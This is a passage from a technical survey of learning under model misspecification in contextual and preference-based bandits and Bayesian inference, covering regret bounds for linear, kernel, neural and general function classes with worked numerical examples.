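This does not harm a learner that only has to predict rewards. Predicting 0 for every action is correct for 9,999 of the 10,000 actions and gives a root mean squared error of 0.0025. In ordinary regression, where training and test cases come from the same distribution, the mean squared error is of order d/n + ε² for n examples, so ε² is not multiplied by d. A bandit learner, however, has to find the best action, and here the one large error is on the only action with a positive reward.

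### Measuring a few actions to predict the rest

The factor √d is also close to the worst case if the learner chooses carefully which actions to measure. Suppose there are 100 features and the learner measures 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If every measured reward is 0.01 too high for the linear model, every estimated weight is also 0.01 too high. An action with all its features equal to 0.1 also has length 1, but the weight errors add up to an error of 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 in its predicted reward, which is √100 times the original error.

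Results from the theory of experimental design show that the amplification need never be much larger. Let ρ(a) be the share of measurements that go to action a, and write

G = Σ ρ(a) a aᵀ

for the matrix that summarises them, with a standing for the action's feature vector. The quantity bᵀG⁻¹b says how uncertain a least-squares prediction for action b is. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of ρ makes this quantity at most d for every action at once. Allowing 2d instead of d reduces the number of different actions the learner has to measure to at most 4d log log d + 16.

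The effect of misspecification then follows in one line. If the reward of action a differs from the linear model by Δ(a), with |Δ(a)| ≤ ε, the error that this causes in the prediction for b is

| Σ ρ(a) Δ(a) bᵀG⁻¹a | ≤ ε · √( Σ ρ(a) (bᵀG⁻¹a)² ) = ε · √( bᵀG⁻¹b ) ≤ ε√(2d).

The reward of b may also differ from the linear model by up to ε, so each prediction is off by at most ε(1 + √(2d)). Choosing the action with the highest predicted reward therefore loses at most twice that amount. With ten features and ε = 0.01, about 49 noiseless measurements are enough to find an action whose reward is within 0.11 of the best, even among a million actions.

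The upper and lower bounds match only in their growth rate. In the hidden-action example, the upper bound on the loss is 6.2, which is about 25 times the hidden reward and far more than could actually be lost.

When rewards are noisy, Lattimore and colleagues repeat the procedure in phases. Each phase measures the remaining actions according to a new design, drops those that look clearly worse, and is about twice as long as the one before. With k actions and n rounds, the regret is at most a constant times

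√( dn log(nk) ) + ε√d · n log n.

The last logarithm appears because in every phase the learner may drop the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by order ε√d. If ε is known, the learner can remove the logarithm by widening the margin for dropping actions.

### Why contextual learners want to know ε

Elimination needs a fixed list of actions, so it is hard to apply to problems where the available actions change with the context. LinUCB is the usual choice for those problems, but Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which a small error in the reward model makes it fail completely.

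The linear part of the reward has weights of ½ and −½ on two features. In each of the first 500,000 of a million rounds, the learner has only one option, with features (0.1, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.1) in even rounds. The linear part gives these options rewards of 0.05 and −0.05, but errors of −0.1 and 0.1 change the rewards to −0.05 and 0.05. LinUCB fits the changed rewards almost perfectly with weights of −½ and ½, which have the opposite signs to the true weights.

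In the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1), whose reward is ½, and (0, 0), whose reward is 0. The fitted model predicts −½ for (2, 1), and LinUCB's exploration bonus has by then fallen to about 0.37, which is too small to raise that estimate above 0. LinUCB therefore picks (0, 0) all 500,000 times, for a regret of 250,000. A smaller ε would only delay this, because the features in the first half could shrink along with the error.

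The learner can fix this by giving each action a second allowance, equal to the most that errors of size ε in the past rewards could have shifted its prediction. In the example, this allowance is 3 for the option (2, 1), so the learner tries that option at once and discovers its value. With this change, the regret is of order d√n log n + ε√(d log n) · n. But computing the allowance requires knowing ε, as does choosing the best γ for SquareCB.

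The doctor cannot, in general, estimate ε from the data. Suppose F contains only constants and a treatment works for each patient with probability ½. The constant 0.5 is then exactly right, so ε is 0. Now suppose instead that the patient's history determines the outcome, with half of all histories leading to certain success and half to certain failure. The best constant is then off by 0.5, so ε is 0.5. If the histories arrive in random order and none occurs twice, the doctor sees the same mixture of successes and failures in both cases.

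The hidden-action problem also makes it hard to detect that the model is wrong. Until the learner finds the good action, every reward it receives is 0, which an exactly linear model also predicts. A common way to handle an unknown quantity is to start with a small guess and double it whenever the data contradict it, but here the data may never contradict the guess.

### Running copies with different guesses

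Foster and colleagues avoid estimating ε. They run about log T copies of a SquareCB-type algorithm, tuned to misspecification levels of e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on. For a million rounds, this means 13 copies, with levels from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. Unless ε is below this range, at least one copy's level is within a factor of e of ε, and an error of that size raises the misspecification term by only about half.

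A second bandit algorithm, the master, treats the copies as its actions. Each round, it picks a copy at random according to its current probabilities and passes the context to that copy. The copy chooses an action and learns from the loss, and the master updates its estimate of that copy's performance.

A copy learns only when the master picks it. If the right copy does badly at first, the master may then pick it too rarely for it to improve. If its probability of being picked has fallen as low as 1%, the learning term in its regret bound can be up to ten times as large. Foster and colleagues design the master so that its own regret bound contains a negative term of the same size, and the two cancel.

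This approach fails for most problems of choosing between learners, because setting the negative term correctly requires knowing the best achievable regret in advance. Here, however, the low probability inflates only the learning term, whose size depends on known quantities, and leaves the misspecification term unchanged. The master therefore works without knowing ε.

For linear rewards, the result is a regret of order

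d√T log T + ε√d · T,

where ε can be the average level. This matches the lower bound apart from the logarithm, and it holds when the available actions change from round to round in an order fixed in advance by an adversary. It settled a question that Lattimore and colleagues had left open. With ten features, a million rounds and ε = 0.01, the two terms are about 138,000 and 32,000, leaving out constants. If ε were known, the first would be about 37,000, so not knowing it is expensive at this scale.

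To handle infinitely many actions, the base algorithm replaces SquareCB's inverse gap weighting with an optimisation that balances low predicted loss against informative measurements. When all actions have the same predicted loss, only informativeness matters, and the optimisation reduces to a classical experimental design problem.

Because it uses the average level, the same guarantee also helps against occasional corruption. If an adversary falsifies 100 rounds in a million, ε_avg is at most √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, so the added regret is of order 10,000 for a fixed d. Algorithms designed for corrupted data typically add regret proportional to the number of corrupted rounds, which would be far less here. Foster and colleagues' method covers a much wider range of errors, but its guarantee is weaker in this special case.

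### Falling back on a safe policy

Running many copies takes computing time, and the method needs an online oracle. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) replaces the copies and the online oracle with a check on the learner's own rewards. Its method starts from a version of FALCON, the algorithm that refits its model at the end of each epoch.

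On the step-function problem from the previous section, a linear version of this algorithm alternates between good and bad epochs. Good choices skew its data, as they did for LinUCB, and make the next model bad. That model's mistakes produce more varied data, so the model after it is good again. Over 50 simulations, the average regret fell at first and later rose.

In the analysis, the timing depends on how FALCON's exploration rate, measured by 1/γ, compares with the model's error ε. The exploration rate falls with each epoch. While 1/γ is larger than ε, regret per round falls as fast as it would under realizability. When the two are about equal, regret per round is of order ε√K. After that it may rise, because the algorithm relies on differences between predictions that are smaller than the model's error.

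The modified algorithm, Safe-FALCON, therefore keeps testing whether average rewards have dropped by more than chance would explain. If they have, it returns to an earlier policy that did well and never resumes normal operation. The learner can't observe ε, but it can use its own rewards to stop near the right moment. The misspecification term is of order ε√K · T, the same as for SquareCB with a known ε. Because Safe-FALCON doesn't need a master algorithm, it also saves a factor of √log T in the learning term.

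Like FALCON, this method needs contexts from a fixed distribution. It also uses its own measure of error, the root mean squared error of the best fit under the least favourable way of choosing actions based on a model in F. No algorithm of this type can improve on the ε√K term by more than a constant factor, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues show.

Their earlier method, from *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, required ε as an input and had a misspecification term of order K^(2/5) ε^(4/5) · T. With ten actions, the older and newer rates are close at ε = 0.05 (0.23 and 0.16 per round), but at ε = 0.001 the older rate is about three times the newer one.

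These guarantees are useful only when ε is small. For the step function, if a learner always chose action 1, the best linear fit would have a root mean squared error of 0.25. With two actions, ε√K is then at least 0.35 per round, which is more than the 0.25 lost by always choosing action 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Safe-FALCON does well on this problem, although it may.

### When the loss is smaller

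The linear growth in these bounds is a worst case, and it can disappear when the best action is clearly better than the others. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the design-based learner finds an action within 0.11 of the best. If the best action leads all others by more than 0.11, the learner must therefore find it, and incurs no regret from then on. Similarly, with noisy rewards, the elimination algorithm that is given ε eventually drops every action but the best if the lead exceeds a constant multiple of ε√d.

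f̄ ranks the best action first whenever that action leads by more than 2ε, but the learner may still need many trials to find it. The hidden action leads by 5ε and the best linear function ranks it first, yet finding it takes thousands of trials. When the lead is between 2ε and roughly ε√d, the class contains a model that would choose perfectly, but finding that model can be as slow as trying every action.

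For linear functions, a constant lead for the best action can reduce regret to logarithmic growth. A lead helps less for general function classes, even under realizability. Foster and Rakhlin construct a class of at most √(2T) functions, with two actions, no noise and a lead of ¼ in every context. Any algorithm has a regret of at least √T/16 on some problem in this class.

Where the errors fall matters as well. Suppose that f̄'s error on each action is at most a fraction ρ of the amount by which that action is worse than the best. The model is then exact for the best action and may be further off for poor ones, which the learner seldom needs to judge precisely. In the SquareCB proof, the squared error of f̄ in a round is at most ρ² times that round's regret, so ρ² · Reg takes the place of ε²T:

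Reg ≤ 2KT/γ + (γ/4)( Reg_Sq(T) + ρ² · Reg ).

If γρ² is at most 2, the last term is at most half the regret, and moving it to the left side shows that misspecification at most doubles the realizable bound. In the example with ten actions and a million rounds, this condition holds for errors of up to 3.4% of each action's shortfall, and the regret is at most 47,000. A uniform error of 0.034 would add about 153,000 to the learning term. But the permitted fraction shrinks as T^(−1/4), so the argument works for a fixed ρ only up to a certain number of rounds.

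Sparsity, meaning that only a few of the features affect the reward, can also help. In 2019 Lattimore and colleagues were only modestly optimistic about this, since sparsity does little even for well-specified linear bandits. But it does help in the simplest case, where the reward is within ε of a multiple of a single feature and the learner doesn't know which one. For each feature, the learner tries the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature. One of these actions maximises the linear part of the reward, so its reward is within 2ε of the best action's.

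If only one of 1,843 features matters and there is no noise, the search takes at most 3,686 trials, and the loss has no factor of √d. If three features matter, the learner has to search about a billion sets of three and try many combinations of weights within each set.

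## What linear, kernel and neural function classes can represent, and what they cost

The learner can partly control the misspecification level ε through the choice of function class. A larger class usually contains a function closer to the truth, but searching it takes more data. How much more depends on the kind of functions it contains.

### Metric entropy and eluder dimension

For a finite class, the regret bounds contain log|F|. For an infinite class, metric entropy can replace log|F| because many of the functions are nearly identical. Metric entropy is the logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed to come within a small distance, usually 1/T, of every member of the class. For linear functions of d features with bounded weights, it is of order d log T. With ten features and a million rounds, d log T is about 140, which is also the value of log|F| for a finite class of about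 10^60 functions.

A low metric entropy is enough for predicting rewards well, and therefore for SquareCB, but optimistic algorithms need more. In the earlier example that defeats them, each of N false functions is wrong in a single context. With a million contexts the metric entropy is only 14, yet an optimistic learner errs in every one of them. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, accounts for this. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) works with the following version. Take a sequence of points x_1, x_2, and so on, with a function f_i from F for each point, such that

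|f_i(x_i) − f*(x_i)| > α and Σ_{j<i} ( f_i(x_j) − f*(x_j) )² ≤ α².

Each f_i fits all the earlier points but is wrong at the next one. The eluder dimension at resolution α is the length of the longest such sequence for α or any larger value. In the example it is a million, because every new context has a false function that fits all the earlier points. For linear functions it is of order d log(1/α), because once a learner has measured d independent directions, it can encounter only a few more points where a function that fits the earlier ones is wrong.

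### Generalised linear models and the constant κ

A generalised linear model passes a weighted sum of d features through an increasing link function μ, so the mean reward is μ(⟨a, θ⟩) for features a and weights θ. Logistic regression is the standard case. The Bradley–Terry model with a linear score is another, with the difference between two responses' features as its input. The link lets the mean level off near 0 and 1, but the model can't represent interactions, such as a preference for short factual answers but long stories, unless the analyst adds them as features.

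In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) require only that the mean reward function belong to the class. Rewards can otherwise follow any distribution between 0 and 1, which is useful for ratings. This flexibility adds nothing for comparisons, because a comparison has a binary outcome and its mean determines the whole distribution.

The link adds a new quantity to the bounds. Write κ for the largest value of 1/μ′, the inverse slope of the link, over the score differences that can occur. For the logistic link, 1/σ′(u) = e^u + 2 + e^(−u). If rewards lie in [−S, S], differences can reach 2S, so

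κ = e^(2S) + 2 + e^(−2S).

This is 9.5 for S = 1 and 22,028 for S = 5. A learner needs about 16 comparisons to estimate the reward difference between two equally good responses with a standard error of 0.5. If the true difference is 10, it needs about 88,000, because the worse response wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

Early proofs treated every round as this uninformative. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists three algorithms for linear rewards, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB, whose regret bounds are all of order κd√T. At S = 5, these bounds are 22,000 times the rate for direct rewards.

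Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that an eluder dimension adapted to the logistic loss can still grow exponentially with S when taken over the whole class. But their lower bound is small for realistic values of S. It is about d/20 at S = 5 and exceeds d only when S is in the hundreds.

They solve the problem by measuring the dimension only at small errors, where the link is nearly straight and the dimension is again of order d, up to logarithms. Larger errors add a regret term that contains e^S but grows only logarithmically with T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that in the version published in 2025, the model's accuracy was checked only on the actions the learner chose, although the definition required accuracy on all actions. That would leave a term that can grow in proportion to T. The 2026 version revises the definition and the proofs, and the objection does not seem to apply to it.

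### How GINOP moves κ out of the leading term

Ben Yahmed and colleagues take a different route with GINOP, an algorithm of September 2026 for comparisons and any class of bounded reward functions. In each round:

1. It fits a reward function f̂ to the past comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every function in F whose log-loss on those comparisons is within a set margin of the best fit's.
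3. For each pair of actions, it computes ω(x, x′), the most that two of these functions disagree about the reward difference between x and x′.
4. It compares the pair that maximises f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

The bonus for comparing an action with itself is zero, because ω(x, x) = 0. The rule therefore favours two actions that both look good and whose difference is still uncertain.

Regret in a round is the average amount by which the two actions fall short of the best action x*. If f* is among the functions kept, regret is at most ω for the chosen pair. This holds because the pair scores at least as high as it would with either action replaced by x*, which gives two inequalities. When we add these to the confidence bounds on the two shortfalls, everything cancels except ω for the chosen pair.

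The last step is to sum ω over the rounds. A comparison is less informative where the link is flat, so the analysis bounds the sum of √σ′ · ω, where σ′ is the link's slope at the pair's true reward difference. This sum is of order √(T · D · log N), where log N is a metric entropy and D is a new "locally sensitive" eluder dimension that weights each squared error by the slope at that point. Dividing by the smallest slope instead would bring κ back into the leading term.

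Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid that division by using the fact that a flat link implies high regret. At the ideal choice, x* against itself, the difference is 0 and the slope is ¼. The slope can fall below ¼ by at most half of the round's regret, because two actions with very different rewards cannot both be good. This leads to an inequality of the form Reg ≤ A + b√Reg, which implies Reg ≤ 2A + 2b². Only b² contains κ. The result, up to constants and logarithms, is

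Reg ≤ √( T · D · log N ) + κ · D² · log N.

For linear rewards, this bound becomes d√T + κd³, and its first term matches the known lower bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore argue that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards.

That is true in the long run, but κ still affects GINOP's bound early on, through the second term. With ten features and S = 5, that term is about 22 million, and it stays larger than the first until about five trillion comparisons. Regret can't exceed 10 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first two million comparisons, compared with the first 490 million for the older bound. With S = 1, the two terms of GINOP's bound are equal after about 900,000 comparisons.

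The second term may be larger than necessary. In simulations with ten features, 30 actions and S = 2, GINOP had lower regret over 2,000 rounds than the three linear algorithms. For that problem, the second term is about 57,000, but regret can't exceed 8,000, so the theorem doesn't explain GINOP's lower regret.

### Kernel spaces

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. Functions of the form f(x) = Σ w_i k(x_i, x), together with their limits, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The squared norm of f is Σ w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j), and the function class contains every function in the RKHS with norm at most B. Equivalently, these functions are linear in an infinite list of features, with a limit on the total size of the weights.

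The norm measures how sharply a function varies relative to the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2 needs a norm of at least 1.5. If the same fall happens over a distance of 0.1, the function needs a norm of at least 20, so a class with norm bound B = 5 excludes it.

The analyst no longer has to find the right features, but still has to make an assumption about smoothness. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) note in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that for some kernels, called universal, a large enough B brings the class within any chosen ε of any continuous function. But the step-function reward from earlier jumps from 0 to 1, so every continuous function is off by at least ½ near the jump, however large B is.

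With infinitely many features, d is useless as a measure of complexity. Its place goes to the maximum information gain,

γ_T = max over T inputs of ½ log det( I + K/λ ),

where K is the matrix of similarities between the inputs and λ is a noise parameter. If the inputs are all identical and λ = 1, the expression for a million rounds is about 7, since each measurement repeats the last. If no two inputs are similar, it is about 347,000. For a linear kernel, γ_T is of order d log T. For the squared exponential kernel with p input dimensions it is of order (log T)^(p+1). For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions and has a smoothness parameter ν, it grows as T^(p/(2ν+p)), up to logarithms.

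*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) applies kernel methods to pairwise comparisons. In each phase, its algorithm, MR-LPF, compares the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, then drops the actions that are unlikely to be best. The surviving actions have similar rewards, so later comparisons fall on the steep part of the link function. The regret bound is of order √(γ_T T) with no factor of κ, the same rate as when rewards are observed directly.

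Two algorithms from 2024 have weaker regret bounds: POP-BO's is of order (γ_T T)^(3/4), and MaxMinLCB's is of order κ²γ_T√T. The extra factor of √γ_T in MaxMinLCB's bound can make it useless. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and six inputs, γ_T is about 1,900 at a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Then √(γ_T T) is 43,000, but γ_T√T is 1.9 million, which allows regret of more than one per round even without κ.

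GINOP's general theorem has the same weakness. For kernels, both D and log N are of order γ_T, so the bound becomes γ_T√T + κγ_T³. To keep the second term smaller than the first, Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume ν > 3p/2. When ν = 2.5, this holds only if the input is one-dimensional.

In Ben Yahmed and colleagues' one kernel experiment, GINOP and MR-LPF performed about equally well, and both beat the two older algorithms. The experiment used 30 evenly spaced actions between −5 and 5 and a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.1. At that scale, neighbouring actions have a similarity of about 0.01, so comparing two actions gives almost no information about the others. The experiment therefore tests how the algorithms handle the link function, but barely tests how well they use a kernel to generalize between actions.

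### Kernel bandits outside their space

All these kernel bounds assume that f* has norm at most B. Bogunovic and Krause study what happens, with direct rewards, when f* is only within ε of such a function. The kernel estimate at a point x is a weighted sum of the past rewards. They show that errors of up to ε in t past rewards can move this estimate by at most

ε · √(t/λ) · s_t(x),

where s_t(x) is the estimate's standard deviation. If the learner knows ε, it can add this amount to its exploration bonus. The standard deviations at the chosen points sum to at most order √(γ_T T) over T rounds, so the errors add ε√T · √(γ_T T) to the regret. The total is of order

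(B√γ_T + γ_T)√T + ε√γ_T · T.

For a linear kernel, the last term reduces to the familiar ε√d loss per round. For a Matérn kernel, γ_T grows as a power of T, so the bound on the loss per round rises with T. For three-dimensional inputs with ν = 2.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.13 after a million rounds and 0.49 after a billion, ignoring constants.

A second algorithm reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, and does not need ε as an input. In phases that double in length, it repeatedly measures the remaining action with the largest standard deviation. At the end of each phase, it drops actions that look clearly worse. Its confidence intervals don't account for misspecification and may be wrong, so it can drop the best action, but a nearly best action provably survives every phase.

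Like other elimination methods, this one needs a fixed list of actions. For contexts drawn from a fixed distribution, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of the first algorithm with different guesses for ε. A master algorithm picks the copy with the smallest regret bound so far, and removes a copy when its rewards are too low to be consistent with its bound. The regret is again of the same order, plus a smaller term.

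They also show that regret of order εT is unavoidable. Suppose the reward is ε at a single point of a continuous range and 0 everywhere else. The zero function belongs to the class and is within ε of the true reward, but a learner cannot find the special point and loses ε in every round. This lower bound lacks the factor √γ_T. For linear kernels, the hidden-action construction gives a lower bound that includes the corresponding √d. For general kernels, the argument does not settle how much of the factor is necessary.

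### Neural networks in the wide limit

A neural network can learn its own features, which should reduce the need for a good kernel. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a network on comparisons to predict rewards. Their algorithm, NDB-UCB, picks the action with the highest predicted reward, then pairs it with the action that has the highest sum of predicted reward and exploration bonus. They justify using a network by saying that Gaussian processes, the usual kernel method, cannot express highly complex functions.

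Their theorem, however, covers only networks wide enough to behave like a kernel method. Training barely changes the weights of such a network, so its output is almost linear in them. The gradient of the output at the random starting weights then serves as a fixed set of features, and the kernel these features define is called the neural tangent kernel.

Let h be the list of true rewards for all the context-action pairs that occur, and H the matrix of tangent-kernel similarities between those pairs. Verma and colleagues assume that H is invertible and that √(2hᵀH⁻¹h) is at most B. An invertible H ensures realizability on those pairs, since some function in the kernel space then matches any given list of rewards exactly. However, B restricts the rewards because it must bound a kernel norm. For rewards in [−1, 1] that follow no pattern the kernel can capture, that norm can grow in proportion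 to √T, and the regret bound then grows at least in proportion to T. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the reward is smooth in the kernel's sense.

The complexity measure is the effective dimension,

d̃ = log det( I + H′/(κλ) ),

where H′ comes from the feature differences between all pairs of actions in every round. It plays the part of the information gain, for the contexts that actually occur. The leading term of the regret bound is κd̃√T, so d̃ must grow more slowly than √T for the bound to be useful.

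The required width is also far larger than the widths used in practice. The theorem requires an approximation error of order 1/T, and its formula for that error contains m^(−1/6) · T^(4/3) for a network of width m. If we ignore the other factors, m must be at least T^14, which is about 10^46 for 2,000 rounds. When Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared NDB-UCB with GINOP over 2,000 rounds, they followed the original paper and used two hidden layers of width 50. The theorem doesn't apply to a network of that size, although such a network can change its features as it learns, which may well help.

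### The published rates side by side

The table gives the leading regret bounds for comparisons, up to constants and logarithms. Every bound assumes that f* belongs to the stated class. All the calculations use the logistic link, although Verma and colleagues also allow other links.

| Class that must contain the true reward | Algorithm | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear functions of d features | MaxInP, CoLSTIM, FGTS.CDB (2021–2024) | κd√T |
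| Linear functions of d features | GINOP (2026) | d√T + κd³ |
| Kernel space with bounded norm | POP-BO (2024) | (γ_T T)^(3/4) |
| Kernel space with bounded norm | MaxMinLCB (2024) | κ²γ_T√T |
| Kernel space with bounded norm | MR-LPF (2025) | √(γ_T T) |
| Kernel space with bounded norm | GINOP (2026) | γ_T√T + κγ_T³ |
| Tangent-kernel space of a very wide network | NDB-UCB (2024) | κd̃√T |
| Any class of bounded functions | GINOP (2026) | √(T · D · log N) + κD² log N |

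Kayal and colleagues point out that the POP-BO paper does not state how its bound depends on κ. They measure regret by how often the best action would win rather than by the reward lost. For S = 5, the reward lost is between 4 and 20 times as large as their measure, so converting between the two changes the regret by far less than a factor of κ.

### What a richer class leaves unrepaired

GINOP works with any class of bounded functions, but its theorem still assumes the Bradley–Terry model and realizability, so it gives no bound when f* is outside F. As with LinUCB, the proof requires f* to stay in the confidence set in every round.

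One way to guarantee realizability is to let F contain every bounded function of K separate actions. Both D and log N in the formula are then of order K, so the bound is of order K√T. The learner shares no information between actions, and the bound is useless when K exceeds √T. GINOP must also search the whole confidence set to compute ω, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient method for general classes to future work.

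No choice of F can correct a wrong link. The annotators who answer at random 10% of the time have a true reward, but the logistic link can turn their judgements into reward differences that no function fits. No reward function fits the three annotators whose majorities form a cycle either, even with a different link. Representing that cycle requires modelling the win probabilities directly, without an underlying reward.

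### How many features to use

The linear bound for direct rewards, d√T + ε√d · T, shows what a larger class costs and what it gains. The following calculation combines its two terms and comes from none of the papers. Suppose the best linear function of d features has an error of d^(−s), so that a larger s means faster improvement as features are added. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound per round is

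d/√T + d^(1/2 − s).

As d increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks if s is above ½. The bound is close to its minimum when the two terms are equal, at d = T^(1/(1+2s)). With s = 1 and a million rounds, this gives 100 features and a bound of 0.2. The bound is 0.33 with ten features and more than 1 with a thousand. With s = 2, the formula gives about 16 features and a bound of 0.03.

When s is ½, the second term equals 1 for every d, and when s is smaller, it grows with d. In both cases, extra features bring the class closer to the true function, but the factor √d cancels or outweighs that improvement, so they don't lower the worst-case bound.

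The error can fall this slowly in simple problems. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and the effect never changes by more than the dose does. If she divides the range into d equal bands and assumes a constant effect in each, her error is at most 1/(2d), so s = 1. With two drugs, the d cells are squares with sides of length d^(−1/2), so s = ½, and with three drugs s = ⅓.

The bound is too pessimistic for this doctor, because an error in one cell doesn't affect her estimates for the others. With 32 dose bands for each of two drugs, she has 1,024 cells and can use the midpoint of each as a separate treatment. Over a million patients, her regret from learning which midpoint is best is about 0.03 per patient, again ignoring constant factors. Using only midpoints adds at most another 0.03, provided the effect never changes by more than the sum of the changes in the two doses.

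A small number of actions, K, also helps. SquareCB's regret bound multiplies ε by √K instead of √d, and for linear functions Reg_Sq(T) is of order d log T. The bound per round is therefore about √K · ( √(d/T) + d^(−s) ). If d is again T^(1/(1+2s)), this falls as T grows for every positive s. With ten actions, s = ½ and a million rounds, d is a thousand features and the bound is 0.2. For a language model that chooses among whole responses, K is far too large for this to help.

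## Bayesian and set-valued hypotheses when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The updated probabilities are the posterior. The usual guarantees assume realizability, which here means that one hypothesis is true and has positive prior probability.

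### Where the posterior settles

Take two hypotheses, P₁ and P₂, and observations drawn independently from a true distribution P*. Each observation changes the logarithm of the posterior odds of P₁ over P₂ by an average of

KL(P* ‖ P₂) − KL(P* ‖ P₁),

where KL(P* ‖ P) is the average under P* of the log-ratio between the true probability of an observation and its probability under P. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, even if both are false. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extend this to infinite-dimensional models, where the posterior concentrates near the points closest to the truth in KL divergence. Such results need conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which it isn't enough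 for the prior to put some weight near the closest distribution.

The closest hypothesis can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a doctor has records of patients who took a drug. The drug's benefit has a utility of 1, a serious reaction has a utility of −200, and headaches have a utility of 0. The two side effects occur independently.

| | Headaches | Serious reactions | Average value of the drug |
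|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 1% | −1 |
| First hypothesis | 50% | 0.01% | 0.98 |
| Second hypothesis | 30% | 1% | −1 |

The first hypothesis has a divergence of 0.036 from the truth and the second has 0.087. After 1,000 records, the odds are typically about 10²² to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, so the doctor gives everyone the drug and loses 1 unit per patient. Further records make her more confident in the first hypothesis. Her 1,000 records contain about 500 headaches and ten serious reactions, and the divergence does not depend on which of these matters to her decision. If she modelled only serious reactions, the second hypothesis would be exactly right and the records would favour it.

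### When the posterior misses a good hypothesis

Even if the closest hypothesis would work well, the posterior may take very long to concentrate on it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrate this with ordinary linear regression. Their models use up to 50 features and assume normal noise with equal variance. In their data, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four features, plus noise, but for about half the points, every feature and the outcome are exactly zero. Only the noise assumption is false. The true mean function is in the class, so realizability holds in the sense that the regression-based bandit proofs require.

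Standard Bayesian regression did very well on data that matched its assumptions. With the zero points added, it favoured models with too many features, predicted badly and was overconfident. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 candidate features than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign that it would never recover with infinitely many features, though they don't prove it.

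The zero points fit any set of coefficients with a zero intercept, so they carry no information about the features' effects, but they halve the average noise variance from 1/20 to 1/40. A model with a single variance therefore underestimates the noise variance of the informative points by half and fits some of their noise. Grünwald and van Ommen also attribute the problem to averaging over hypotheses. A mixture can give the data a higher probability than any single hypothesis does, and Bayesian updating favors this even when the mixture's mean predictions are poor.

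Their remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is the standard posterior, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. If the noise variance in this problem is fixed at 1/40, η = ½ gives the informative points the weight they would have under their true variance of 1/20.

A learner doesn't know the right η in advance, and the usual Bayesian criterion gives a value near 1, which doesn't help. For each candidate η, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the tempered posterior on the earlier ones. It computes each hypothesis's log-loss separately, then averages the losses over the posterior. Suppose the posterior is split equally between two hypotheses that give the observed outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, for a log-loss of 0.69, but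 the average of their separate log-losses is 1.20. SafeBayes uses the second number, so it penalises a posterior spread over conflicting hypotheses.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. Grünwald had earlier proved that a version of SafeBayes converges to the closest hypothesis, but the theorem requires bounded likelihood ratios, and normal noise makes them unbounded. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

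Tempering wouldn't help the doctor. With η = ½, her odds after 1,000 records would still favor the wrong hypothesis, by about 10¹¹ to 1 instead of 10²² to 1.

### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior or model

Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm in which the learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior each round and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that, with K actions and T rounds, the regret is at most 14√(KT) on average over problems drawn from the learner's prior. With ten actions and a million rounds, this bound is about 44,000.

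If problems come from a different prior than the learner assumes, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the extra loss over T rounds by 2T²B times the total variation distance between the two priors, where B bounds the spread of the actions' mean rewards. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. For 100 rounds, B = 1 and a distance of 0.001, the extra loss is at most 20. For a million rounds, the bound is useful only if the distance is below 0.0000005.

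Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe actions that succeed half the time and risky ones that may succeed three quarters of the time. The learner's prior gives each risky action only a 1/T² chance of being that good. With ten risky actions and 1,000 rounds, the chance that it ever tries one is at most about 1%. If one of them is good, the learner loses 0.25 in nearly every round and never collects the data that would correct its prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that standard guarantees for a fixed true problem avoid this by assuming diffuse priors, which make the learner explore every action enough.

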